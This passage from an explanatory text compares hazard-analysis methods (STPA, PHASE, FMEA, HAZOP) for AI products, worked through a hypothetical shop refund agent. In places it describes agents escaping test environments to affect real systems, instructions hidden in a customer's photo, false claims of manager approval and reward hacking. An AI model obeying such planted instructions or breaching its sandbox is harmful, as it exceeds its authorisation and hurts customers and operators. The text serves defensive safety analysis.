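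Neither technique dealt with how the company obtained the pictures. Rismani and colleagues mention that artists complain about developers training models on their work and fear for their income. But the data scope began after the company had chosen its sources, and income wasn't one of the six losses. This is the boundary problem that Vesely and colleagues warned about. The use scope also assumed a filmmaker working in good faith, and none of its nine unsafe control actions involves someone trying to get past the filters.

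### Why the division into steps matters

Every entry in an FMEA belongs to a step. In the data scope, the steps were six filtering operations, such as removing sensitive records and removing captions that consist mostly of numbers. The analyst therefore examined each filter closely, but no step covered one team telling another what to filter, so the analyst had nowhere to record that the instruction came late. The FMEA would probably have found the delay if the analyst had added such a step. STPA made the delay hard to miss because the analyst had to draw the two teams and the command between them.

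STPA obscures other details, such as the differences between the six filters, which its diagram showed as one box called "filter data". The analyst could still consider the filters separately, and sometimes did, but the diagram did not require it.

The refund agent shows how an FMEA of the agent's own steps can miss a hazard. Suppose the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days, but the employee who maintains the agent's instructions hears about it a week later. During that week, the agent reads each message correctly, finds the right order, applies the old 30-day policy and refuses refunds that customers are owed. An analyst who checks each step for failures will find none. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to hazards. In an STPA of the shop,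 the late update would be an unsafe control action.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who know a process well should do its FMEA, and that people with a view across teams should do the STPA. They would start the STPA before the FMEA, because it is often harder to change how teams and components interact than to change one component.

### How far to trust the comparison

The lead author carried out both techniques on the same material. Anything noticed during one analysis could have carried over to the other, so the study can't show how much each technique finds by itself. Four team members had training or industry experience in the techniques, but none had ten years in safety engineering.

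The finding that unaltered techniques reveal social harms is also weaker than it looks. The researchers judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes in data preparation had clear social or ethical implications. But they had presented a classification of social harms at the artists' workshops, and they used the workshop material in all six analyses. An analyst using the same worksheet without that preparation might have listed only technical failures, such as blurry pictures and slow servers.

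The team could compare its lists only with published research, which can confirm a known problem but not a new one such as the missing slang. The team acknowledges that it is hard to validate predictions of failures that haven't happened. A later collection of incidents, like the GitHub reports about coding agents, would be a better test.

Rismani and colleagues consider it an advantage that they needed no details of the image model. This also limits the results, because most of the entries would apply to any image generator, good or bad. Khlaaf and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Codex first. The findings about filters and teams probably apply to chatbots too, which often have similar filters around them. But an image generator doesn't hold long conversations or operate tools, so the study doesn't cover those.

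### PHASE, an adaptation of STPA

After this comparison, the lead author continued with STPA. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) turned it into a guideline for people who build AI products and have no training in system safety. They revised the guideline, called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), in 2026.

PHASE is based on three case studies. One reused the text-to-image analysis. Another covered a system that a Dutch hospital is developing to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies. It uses linear regression, which adds up weighted measurements to estimate risk. The third covered an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with diabetes. Its dosing software would use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error from a reward signal. Clinicians weren't yet acting on the sepsis predictions,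 and the insulin software was still at the research stage.

PHASE has four steps, like STPA. The sepsis system shows how they work.

1. **List the losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses, usually four to six, and includes poor performance and social harms as well as injury. For the hospital, these include a baby's death, wasted time, a physician's loss of credibility and a breach of privacy. The analyst then draws a boundary around a process, such as data collection or clinical use, and not around the model. The reason is that developers can choose the data and the design but can't directly control what the model learns. Each boundary gets its own hazards, such as a physician diagnosing sepsis too late.

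2. **Draw the control diagram.** PHASE allows the AI system's place in the diagram to depend on how people use it. If physicians may ignore the alarm, they are in control and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the alarm becomes a command and the system sits above the physician. The software is identical in both cases, but the hazards are different.

3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The sepsis system might fail to raise an alarm, raise a false one, raise it late or raise too many. A physician might order a blood test too late or order one that the baby doesn't need. The clinical scope had twelve unsafe control actions.

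4. **Explain how each one could happen.** These explanations are called loss scenarios. A physician might misunderstand the alarm, for instance, or stop paying attention after too many false ones. In the scope that covers model development, engineers might choose the model's inputs without asking clinicians.

Most of this is ordinary STPA, and Rismani and colleagues say that its third step needed little modification. They claim to add a wider range of losses, changing roles in the diagram, and loss scenarios for capabilities that change over time. The guideline stops before the step of writing detailed safety requirements, which is where an analysis starts to change a product.

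The insulin case supports the suspicion that the social findings of 2023 depended on the analyst's starting material. The analysis of the pump in operation produced 17 unsafe control actions. They involved too much insulin, too little insulin or insulin at the wrong time, and none directly concerned a social or ethical risk.

There is little evidence that PHASE works for people other than its developers. Four people tried an early draft, students used a version in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems, and the developers presented it at workshops, including one at Stanford. They report that the feedback helped them improve the guideline, but they don't compare what PHASE users found with what other analysts found. No independent use or test of PHASE from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Its case studies don't include an AI agent. Rismani and colleagues advise having several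 analysts work separately and compare their lists, because the results depend so much on individual judgement.

### When the model changes after the analysis

Engineers usually apply STPA to systems with fixed capabilities, such as pumps. An AI developer may retrain or replace a model every few months, and users may find new purposes for it in between. Rismani and colleagues therefore add a class of loss scenario in which a system's capabilities or uses change faster than its safeguards.

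The text-to-image case contains a version of this problem, in which a team launches a product with filter settings left over from an earlier use. A more capable model could cause the same problem even if the settings were correct. Suppose a company's old image model could draw only garbled lettering, and its new one can draw readable text. A filter that checks pictures for nudity will work as well as before, but it will let through a poster with a racist slogan, even though no component has failed and the original analysis was correct when the team wrote it.

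It can be hard to know when to redo the analysis. The PHASE guideline recommends updating it as the product changes, especially when the control diagram changes, but retraining a model may leave the diagram unchanged. For example, the refund agent's supplier might replace its model with one that can read photographs. The diagram already has an arrow for messages from customers, so it doesn't change, but a customer can now hide an instruction to the agent in a photo of a broken lamp.

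Rismani and colleagues suggest recording such changes in the part of the diagram that describes how a controller understands the process it controls. They also report that developers have little insight into what their models have learned, so somebody has to discover the changes by testing. Analysts could write down the assumption about the model's capabilities behind each entry, such as "the agent can't read images", test those assumptions whenever the model changes, and reopen only the entries whose assumptions no longer hold. They would still need a new analysis to find entirely new hazards.

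An STPA takes little enough time to be worth repeating. At 10 to 12 hours per scope, redoing three scopes would take one person most of a working week. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies try STPA on one narrow threat and repeat it after adding safeguards, and says they should often be able to reuse parts of the first analysis. The losses and most of the diagram should stay the same when the model changes. The loss scenarios and the scores in an FMEA are more likely to need revision, because both depend on what the model can do.

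A company that rents its model may not know when the supplier changes it. The company can include the supplier in its control diagram, with "replace the model" as a command and advance notice to the company as the feedback that should accompany it. If the supplier sends no notice, the company's analysis can go out of date without anyone there finding out.

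## FMEA worksheets for chatbots and agents

Since 2025, several groups have published FMEA rows for chatbots and agents. Few have scored the rows for severity, occurrence and detection, because the groups had little data and the same failure can be trivial in one product and dangerous in another.

### The AI-FMEA

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list twelve failure modes in a table that they call an AI-FMEA. They assign each failure mode to one or more of four levels:

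1. Technical component: the model, its data or the supporting software fails, for example by making an unsupported statement or timing out.
2. Operational loop: each output may look plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, trusts old information in its memory, retries without limit or asks for help too late.
3. Agentic conduct: the agent's actions break rules on matters such as authorisation, privacy or honesty.
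4. Network and governance: the trouble comes from the way several agents work together, or from weak oversight.

Four of the rows, slightly shortened, give an idea of the table.

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Detection signals | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 1 | New users, policies or document collections | Errors on a fixed set of check cases | Drift monitoring, targeted re-evaluation |
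| Unsafe actions | 2–3 | Ambiguous procedures, excess permissions, no way to undo | Actions outside the task, access to credentials, attempted destructive commands | Minimal permissions, an independent check on actions, confirmation, rollback |
| Information loss between agents | 4 | Summaries and free-form messages | Critical facts missing after a handover | Structured messages, excerpts from the original source, fewer handovers |
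| Escape from a test environment | 3–4 | Reduced safeguards, unintended network access | Traffic across the boundary, probing of live systems | Lists of permitted destinations, automatic isolation |

The table has no scores and no column for effects, so an operator who adopts it has to work out what each failure would do in their own product. It can still serve as a checklist. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA among the strategies that manage risk without probabilities. The table's column of detection signals is more useful than a detection score would be, because it lists what to look for.

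The levels help an analyst find more than one control for the same incident. Pan and colleagues apply them to tests of hacking skills in which agents reached real systems. An agent found a network route out of the test environment (level 1), kept going past the intended boundary (level 2) and affected real systems without authorisation (level 3), while the people in charge had weak oversight of the environment (level 4). Closing the network route would have stopped this incident, but controls at the other levels could help when somebody overlooks another route. A team that scores its rows would need to avoid counting one incident four times.

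Pan and colleagues don't report using the table on a language model. Their three case studies cover self-driving cars, an image-style laboratory test of a classifier and a simulation of perception errors. The car study includes both the miles driven and a count of 479 occasions on which test cars left autonomous mode, which together give a rate. Agent operators usually lack such data. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest using hours of work or numbers of tool calls in place of miles.

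### Why hallucination makes an awkward row

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. Pan and colleagues give it a single row, and Vinay's *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) puts it first in an unscored list of fifteen.

Hallucination fits badly among the failure modes in a hardware worksheet. An amplifier that fails open has changed physically, and an engineer can work out the effect from the circuit diagram and replace the part. When a language model invents a delivery date, it has continued the text with likely words, as it does when the date is right, so there is no faulty part to replace. Vinay attributes hallucinations to this preference for likely text over true text.

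The effect of a hallucination depends on how the text is used. If the refund agent invents the country where a customer's lamp was made, she probably won't care. If it invents the delivery date, it may refuse a refund she is owed or pay one she isn't. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to a bank account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. Vinay adds that other software will use an invented fact without receiving any error signal.

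A plain chatbot can cause losses too. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Its answer was only text, but it concerned money and came from the company that set the fares.

An analyst who gives hallucination one row therefore has to choose one severity for errors ranging from a false statement about the lamp's origin to a refused refund or worse. Scoring the worst case puts the row at the top of every worksheet, so its rank gives no guidance, while averaging the severities hides the serious cases.

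Definitions of failure also differ. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the model's written reasoning was invalid, and count it as a success when a model notices that it lacks support and hands the case to a person. This is sensible for an agent, since a model that guesses correctly once may not do so again. It is hard to apply, though, because a model may write its reasoning to fit an answer it has already reached, as they acknowledge.

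*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) criticises existing lists of agent failures for not connecting them to components. If the refund agent gives a wrong delivery date, the cause could be a mistake in the database, a lookup tool that reads the wrong field, or a model that miscopies a correct record. The customer would see the same wrong date in all three cases, but the shop would need a different repair for each.

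### Rows for each task, with signals and tests

One option is to replace a general failure in the worksheet with a row for each task in which it can happen, because failure rates can differ by task. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* graded answers that language models wrote for radiology patients, and sorted the errors into misinterpretations, omissions and hallucinations. On questions about the meaning of terms, every model got the top grade more than 97% of the time. On questions about how confident a diagnosis was, 31.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers were ambiguous or incomplete, and a further 6.2% were inaccurate or contained clinically significant errors.

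An FMEA of this chatbot with one row for "wrong or incomplete answer" would merge a task that goes wrong less than 3% of the time with one that goes wrong about 38% of the time. Each row should also be specific to one model. GPT-4o mini left something out of 30.2% of its answers about diagnostic confidence, compared with 0.2% for Grok, so a hospital that switched between them would have to rescore the row even if nothing else had changed.

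Each row should also have a signal that people or programs can observe and a test that tries to provoke the failure. Feng and colleagues did something similar for coding agents, defining each class of harm by an effect that a program could check. For the refund agent, three rows might replace "hallucination".

| Task | Failure mode | Signal | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order record | The reply gives a delivery date that differs from the record | A program compares the two dates | Ask for refunds on orders delivered 29, 30 and 31 days ago |
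| Explain the policy | The reply promises a benefit that the policy doesn't contain | A reviewer can't find the promise in the current policy | Ask about goods that the policy excludes |
| Report the result | The reply confirms a refund that the agent hasn't issued | The refund tool's log has no matching payment | Make the refund tool return an error |

None of these rows requires anyone to decide whether the model has "hallucinated". The shop can check the dates and payments automatically because it has reliable records of both. The policy row is harder to check because a promise may be vague or may follow from two rules taken together, so a person will sometimes have to judge it.

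The signals have to cover business rules as well as facts. Vinay notes that an output can have a valid form and still break such a rule without the software raising an alarm. The refund tool accepts a command to refund 400 dollars as valid, so the shop needs a separate signal for refunds over 100 dollars.

### Risk priority numbers for the refund agent

Suppose the shop now scores three of its failure modes from 1 to 10. All the scores are invented. The severity score is for the worst effect the team thinks plausible.

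| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | The agent gives a customer the address on someone else's order | A violent former partner finds a customer's new home | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Apply the policy | The agent refuses a refund that the policy promises | An honest customer loses the price of a lamp | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
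| Issue the refund | The agent pays 400 dollars because the customer claims a manager's approval | The shop loses money | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

The payment row has the lowest number because the shop's daily accounts list every refund over 100 dollars. The shop learns about the other two failures only if a customer complains or an employee happens to read the conversation.

The address leak and the refused refund both score 100. The leak could lead to a customer's death and the refusal costs her 40 dollars, but a team that follows the ranking would treat them as equally urgent. Ten other combinations also give 100, including a severity of 1 with 10 for both occurrence and detection, which describes a harmless failure that happens constantly and nobody notices. The three scales allow 1,000 combinations but only 120 different products, so ties like this are common.

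Multiplying the scores also treats them as amounts, when they are only ranks. An address leak with a severity score of 10 isn't necessarily two and a half times as bad as a refused refund with a score of 4. On one occurrence scale used for medical AI, a score of 1 means that a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and a score of 10 means more than 5%. The second failure is more than 500 times as frequent, but its score is only ten times as high.

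The detection score causes another problem for agents because it can fall even when a check comes too late to prevent harm. If the shop pays an employee to read every conversation the next morning, it might lower the detection score for the address leak from 5 to 2. The risk priority number would then fall to 40, the same as for the mistaken payment, but the former partner would already have the address. Finding a mistaken payment a day later has some value because the shop could perhaps recover the money. For failures that nobody can undo, the score should count only checks that work before the action takes effect. Pan and colleagues recommend a measure of this kind, the proportion of unsafe actions that the operator intercepts before they have any external effect.

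Engineers have tried to fix the risk priority number. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews versions that use fuzzy logic, in which a score can count as partly "medium" and partly "high". This reduces the effect of one person's choice between a 6 and a 7, but somebody has to tune the rules, and the method doesn't supply missing data. The review also covers using language models to produce the scores, and it found their estimates inconsistent enough to need human checking.

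A simpler repair is to look at severity first, as the grid for Codex did with catastrophic hazards. The shop could require someone to deal with any row scored 9 or 10 for severity before the team looks at the multiplied scores. The address leak would then come first.

### Scores without data

Published scores for AI systems are often based on little more evidence than the invented ones above. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, explain theirs unusually clearly. Their example is not a language model but an AI system that marks organs or tumours on medical scans for a physician to interpret. Like a company that rents a language model, the clinic can't see how the supplier's model works.

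They consider three causes of a faulty prediction. A hardware failure scores 1 for occurrence, 5 for severity and 1 for detection, for a product of 5. Improper input scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. A model that isn't robust scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, the highest number in their table. They give it an 8 for severity because the system might miss a tumour, and a 10 for detection because nobody might notice. They argue that a clinic without information about the model's robustness has to assume that the model is unreliable.

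The 240 therefore reflects missing information more than any measured defect. Scoring this way is a reasonable means of pressing suppliers to share their robustness tests, as Mercolli and colleagues want, since a clinic that received good results could lower the scores. But 240 isn't a true worst case. They score occurrence at only 3 because they assume that nobody will attack the system and that the input will be of the expected kind. An occurrence score of 10 would give 800. The refund agent's owner couldn't assume that nobody will attack the system, because some customers will lie to get money.

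The table also has a real example of the ranking problem. Every row in which a person misreads the results, chooses the wrong treatment or applies it wrongly has a severity of 10, but none of these rows scores above 120, and the top row has a severity of 8.

Even the definitions of the scores can change the result. In the 2024 paper, a detection score of 10 means that the clinic detects a failure in at most 20% of cases. In an earlier version, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), a 10 means that more than 20% of failures go undetected. The difference matters for AI systems, whose detectors are often mediocre. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a detector for ungrounded tool calls, such as calls with invented details. With false alarms limited to 1% of sound calls, it caught about 39% of the ungrounded ones, on both familiar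 data and a new kind of data. Because it misses about 61%, its score is 10 under the 2022 definition but lower under the 2024 one.

The occurrence scale has a similar weakness. Mercolli and colleagues took their scales from radiotherapy, where a failure rate above 5% is bad enough to get the top score of 10, labelled "inevitable". GPT-4o mini failed on 16.1% of the radiology answers overall and on about 38% of those about diagnostic confidence. Both rates score 10, so an improvement from about 38% to 16.1% wouldn't change the score. Mercolli and colleagues acknowledged in the 2022 version that scores based on data would be preferable to expert judgement. A team with data from a language model would need a scale that distinguishes between failure rates above 5%.

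### Severity without likelihood

Some researchers score only severity, which avoids the need for the missing frequency data. Syed and colleagues rate twelve examples of agent failure, five as critical and seven as high. They describe the ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated, and they assume a typical high-stakes setting for each. With only two levels in use, the ratings do little to rank the failures. An agent that deletes active files because their names contain "old" is rated high, while one that sends spam to get more email replies is rated critical, and many companies would reverse those two ratings.

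The ratings also combine four criteria: how far the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether people could detect the problem before it caused harm. A team that copied these ratings into a worksheet and multiplied them by a detection score would count detectability twice.

In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) built an automatic system to flag risky chatbot answers to patients' questions. They asked a nurse to rate five answers that the system commonly misclassified, based on what could happen if a patient followed them. Ratings ran from 1, for discomfort or inconvenience, to 5, for life-threatening or irreversible harm. They state that they left out likelihood, unlike ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices.

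The nurse gave the highest rating, a 3, to an answer suggesting that medication or exercise could cure rheumatism, which the experts who had labelled the data considered acceptable. An answer about admitting an elderly relative to a care home got a 1, although the same experts had marked it as medically risky. These judgements don't necessarily conflict, because the experts were looking for inaccurate information and the nurse was looking for harm, so a team can't take its severity scores from a dataset of labelled errors. With one nurse and five answers, the study also can't show whether another nurse would have agreed, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

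Scoring severity alone would put the address leak at the top of the shop's list, which is better than the tie, but the scores would not reflect prevention. If the shop built the 100-dollar limit into the refund tool, the agent could no longer pay 400 dollars, and the occurrence score would drop to 1. The severity score would stay at 5, because a 400-dollar payment would cost the shop just as much if it somehow happened. The worksheet would therefore show no benefit from the shop's best control.

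### Severity scores for a running agent

An FMEA is usually a design document. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) applies FMEA scoring to a system that is already running, to decide which of its failures a person should investigate. The method scores severity, probability and exposure (how much of the system a failure affects and for how long), but not detection. Omitting detection makes sense for failures that a monitor has already found, but a failure that no monitor finds is never scored.

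The four severity levels come from a US Department of Defense standard. A catastrophic failure stops automatic processing, and a person reviews a critical one before anyone relies on the result. Marginal failures are sampled periodically, and software handles negligible ones.

The test system was an agent for financial auditors, meant to find errors in sets of ten documents such as invoices and bank statements. Boston and colleagues generated documents for 120 fictional companies and planted one error in each of 100 sets. They ran the agent 220 times, including once on a clean version of every set. The agent had known faults. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the part meant to compare documents never received the other documents. Eight monitors checked its records, each with a suggested severity set in advance.

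| What the monitor checked | Findings | Severity | Who handled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether extracted data matched the document | 10,057 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Whether a run extracted less than other runs | 23 | Critical | A person |
| Whether one stage took an unusual share of the time | 74 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |
| Whether the agent processed all the expected documents | 220 | Critical | A person |
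| Other checks | 79 | Marginal | Automatic tracking |

Of the 10,453 findings, 243 went to people, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of those came from a mistake in the simulator, which counted hidden files and so put the expected number of documents in each set at 20 instead of ten. The other 23 concerned the agent. The experiment used severity alone because Boston and colleagues had no deployment from which to estimate probability or exposure.

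The severity levels are also questionable. Most of the 10,057 marginal findings arose because the agent read everything as an invoice. It reported no problem in any document, so it missed all 100 planted errors, and the monitors couldn't tell the sets with errors from the clean ones. Boston and colleagues define a critical failure as one that produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings. By that definition the invoice defect looks critical, but the system sent it to automatic tracking, where no person would review it. Boston and colleagues argue that such defects must be repaired before monitors can find subtler errors.

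An ordinary worksheet would have listed the defect in one row, and an engineer who saw it would probably have fixed the defect first. The method does group failures into classes, and scoring those groups would be safer than scoring thousands of separate findings with a severity that somebody chose before the monitor ran. Boston and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic documents and a system with known faults, so it remains untested on a working agent.

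### Failure modes between agents

A worksheet with a row for each part can also miss failures that arise when several agents work together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe six such failure modes in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide written for Australia's Gradient Institute. They warn that agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe together. The guide covers "governed" systems, in which one organisation controls all the agents.

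Suppose the shop divides its work among three agents. One summarises the customer's message, one checks the claim against the policy and one issues the refund. The right-hand column shows how each failure might occur in this setup.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error spreads and the others reinforce it | The summary wrongly states that the lamp never arrived, and both other agents repeat this |
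| Communication failure | Agents misread or lose information, or talk in circles | The summary omits that the customer has already had a refund |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | One misleading courier's note fools all three |
| Conformity bias | Agents agree with each other instead of judging independently | The checker approves a claim because the summary calls it valid |
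| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows | The paying agent assumes that the checker has seen the order record |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue their own objectives and get a worse result together | One agent aims to close cases quickly and another aims to keep refunds low, so customers get fast refusals |

Reid and colleagues deliberately leave out severity, because it depends on the organisation and what it uses the agents for. Tamayo and colleagues leave out likelihood. A company that wants a full worksheet has to supply whatever is missing. Severity is usually easier to estimate than likelihood, since a shop, for example, knows what a wrong refund costs.

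To estimate likelihood, Reid and colleagues recommend simulations, data from real operation, comparison with a baseline, red teaming and tests of what the agents can do. They suggest testing in stages so that the possible harm increases only as evidence accumulates. The shop could begin with simulated customers, then let the agents propose refunds for employees to approve, and later let them issue small refunds without approval. The guide doesn't put the results on a numerical scale. It focuses mainly on whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which a single score would hide.

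Most of these failures would not fit in a worksheet with one row for each agent. The shop could fix this by adding a row for each handover and asking what the message might leave out or get wrong. The controls in the AI-FMEA suit these rows well. For example, if the summary has to include the customer's own words, the checker can notice that the summary omits an earlier refund.

The worksheet should also record what new information each agent adds. Pan and colleagues point out that an agent with no new information only reprocesses the evidence the others have used, and may lose some of it. A checker that reads only the summary does little to prevent a wrong refund, even if its own row in the worksheet has a good score. It would do more if it looked up the courier's delivery record itself.

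## HAZOP guide words for language model behaviour

Asking what a message between two agents might omit or get wrong is already close to doing a HAZOP. The guide words suit a chemical plant because each pipe carries a known substance at a known rate, whereas most of the flow in a chatbot or an agent is text.

No complete HAZOP of a deployed language model application appears to be public. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* lists HAZOP as an option for such applications. Chambers (2025), in slides from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, proposes adapting it to industrial AI and says this could be "an initial step". Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, instead used a language model to help write a HAZOP of a water production system. The closest evidence comes from an underwater robot and two medical conversation systems.

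### Three levels for an underwater vehicle

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted HAZOP to machines that contain machine-learning components. Their example is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers into it. Its cameras feed pictures to YOLO, a model that locates objects in images, and other software plans a path from the result. The researchers thought the vehicle too complex for a single HAZOP, so they carried out one at each of three levels:

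- System: the user, the hardware and the flow of data between components.
- Machine-learning lifecycle: the steps by which people build and install the model, such as collecting and labelling pictures.
- Inside the model: its layers, or groups of layers, such as the part that extracts features from a picture.

At the system level, the analysis is mostly ordinary HAZOP. Applying the guide word "no" to the vehicle's action describes a case where the vehicle does nothing while the current pushes it into an unsafe area. One cause is a loss of camera data, which an acoustic guidance system would compensate for.

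At the lifecycle level, a person might mislabel training pictures and make the model less accurate. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because bad labels can't damage anything until someone puts the model into a vehicle. They also applied the guide word "wrong" to feature extraction inside the model and identified badly chosen settings as a possible fault, such as a pooling layer (which condenses the picture) that discards too much information.

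They had to change the vocabulary for the two lower levels.

| Guide word | Meaning below the system level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | A structure, definition or setting is incomplete | Redefined |
| More, less | There is a large or small amount of data | Redefined |
| Wrong | A setting or data value is wrong | New |
| Invalid | A value or flow may conflict with other components | New |
| Incomplete | A data value is incomplete | New |
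| Incapable | People can't label part of the data | New |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has changed the data | New |

"Perturbed" is the most useful addition because none of the usual guide words prompts a team to think about an attacker. It led the researchers to consider poisoned training data. "Wrong" is less useful because a team is already looking for errors, whereas "reverse" suggests a particular error that the team might have overlooked.

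Qi and colleagues also tried to trace causes from one level to another by matching guide words. For example, "no localisation", meaning that the vehicle loses its estimated position, might explain "no action". They concede that this works only when the experts choose identical words. As an alternative, they sketched a probabilistic model with made-up probabilities. They didn't compare the three-level method with an ordinary HAZOP of the same vehicle, so it's unclear how many hazards the extra levels added.

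Only the system level carries over easily to the refund agent, where it would cover the order database, the refund tool and the messages between them. The shop rents its model, so only the supplier could examine how people collected and labelled the training data. The level inside the model is the hardest to apply, because nobody assigned jobs to the layers of a language model, whereas in an image model one block extracts features and another detects objects. Qi and colleagues allow a team to stop early. They assume that problems are easier to fix at the higher levels, so a team that has dealt with every hazard there can skip the model's interior. The shop can deal with the hazard of large payments at the system level by putting the 100-dollar limit into the refund tool.

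### Deviation classes from model testing

A HAZOP team that can't look inside a model could still use what others have learned about how such models go wrong. McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, propose a way to do this in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They start from a gap between AI developers and safety engineers. Developers test what a general-purpose model can do in any setting, such as whether it could help with a cyberattack, while safety engineers analyse one product in the place where people use it. Someone who wants a language model to plan ships' voyages needs both kinds of analysis.

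McDermid and colleagues propose the "GPAI deviation class" as the link, where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Examples include distributional shift, in which the inputs in use differ from those in training, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its training signal without doing what its developers wanted. They compare these classes to the physics of failure. Corrosion, for instance, can ruin many kinds of part, but an engineer still has to work out what it would do to a particular valve.

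They illustrate that step with a self-driving car that moves from French roads to German ones. "Distributional shift" is too vague to act on, so the analyst asks narrower questions. Does either country have signs that the other lacks? Do the shared signs mean the same thing? Are they the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance? Each question leads to a possible unsafe manoeuvre and to something engineers can check.

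McDermid and colleagues see two ways to obtain usable classes. Researchers could refine general ideas such as reward hacking until analysts can interpret them for a given product. Or they could start from the results of model tests, red teaming and field trials and derive the classes from those. The second way looks more practical for a company like the shop. Suppose red teamers find that a model tends to believe people who claim authority. The shop's HAZOP team could add "accepts claimed authority" to its guide words and try it on every flow:

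- At the refund tool, a customer claims that a manager has approved 400 dollars.
- At the order lookup, someone who claims to be the courier asks for a delivery address.
- At the handover, a customer claims that an employee has already reviewed the case, so the agent doesn't pass it on.

One test result gives the team three deviations with a shared cause, which they would have had to find separately with the standard guide words. However, the list can contain only weaknesses that testers have found and the supplier is willing to share.

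McDermid and colleagues call the proposal speculative in a footnote and say that it needs conceptual and empirical work. They think manual analysis can't keep up with the scale and pace of general-purpose AI, and suggest software that injects simulated deviations into models. The scheme would not cover some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The consequences of such a theft could reach far beyond any one product. They compare it to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once.

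### Guide words on the refund call and on the reply

The refund agent produces two kinds of output. One is a call to the refund tool, which has an amount, a recipient and a time. The other is the written reply to the customer.

The shop's intention for the refund call is to pay the customer who placed the order the amount that the policy allows, once, after checking the order. Guiochet, whose walking-frame study combined guide words with conditions, also wrote guide words for messages, which cover a message's order and timing, its sender and receiver, the conditions for sending it, and its contents. Applied to the refund call, they give deviations like these.

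| Property | Guide word | Deviation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | More | The agent pays 400 dollars for a 40-dollar lamp | The tool rejects amounts above the price or the 100-dollar limit |
| Amount | Reverse | The agent enters minus 40 dollars, and the payment software charges the customer | The tool accepts only positive amounts |
| Recipient | Other than | The agent pays a customer whose order number appears in a courier's note | The tool pays only the customer in the current conversation |
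| Recipient | As well as | The agent pays both the buyer of a gift and the person who received it | The tool allows one refund per item |
| Time | Before | The agent pays before it has looked up the order | The tool refuses until a lookup has taken place |
| Time | After | The agent pays after an employee has already settled the case | The tool checks for earlier refunds |
| Number of calls | More | The tool responds slowly, the agent calls it again, and the customer gets 80 dollars | The tool ignores duplicate requests |

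The guide word "reverse" is as useful here as it is for pipes, because few people would think of a negative refund from the tool's description. Ordinary software can apply every control in the table, whatever the model writes.

The work is manageable too. Guiochet's list has 29 combinations for each message, so the refund agent's three tools would give 87. In his studies of three robots, an analyst considered between 676 and 2,196 message deviations per robot, and each study took less than half a month of one person's time. For one factory robot, the analyst found a meaningful interpretation for 589 of 1,397 deviations, compared with 87 of 2,196 for another.

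The shop's intention for the reply is something like "answer the customer helpfully and accurately". Some guide words still produce deviations from this intention. "No" gives a customer who never receives a reply. "Part of" gives a reply that answers only one of her two questions. "As well as" gives a correct answer that also contains someone else's address, the most serious failure in the shop's worksheet. "Reverse" gives a message refusing a refund that the agent has just paid.

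Even the guide word "more" is difficult to apply to a language model, because the team has to decide what there could be more of. A reply could be too long, or so apologetic that it admits legal liability. In a chemical plant, the team takes temperature, pressure and flow from the process itself. A reply has no process drawing that lists its properties, so the team has to come up with them, and it will find deviations only in the properties it thought of.

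The guide word "other than" does not help a team identify hazards in a language model's replies, because it covers every unintended reply without suggesting any in particular. An unintended reply could promise a free replacement, insult the customer, give her tax advice or tell her to rewire the lamp while it is plugged in. In a plant, "other than" means the wrong substance in the pipe, and the team can list the substances on the site. There is no such list for a language model, which can produce nearly anything that people write.

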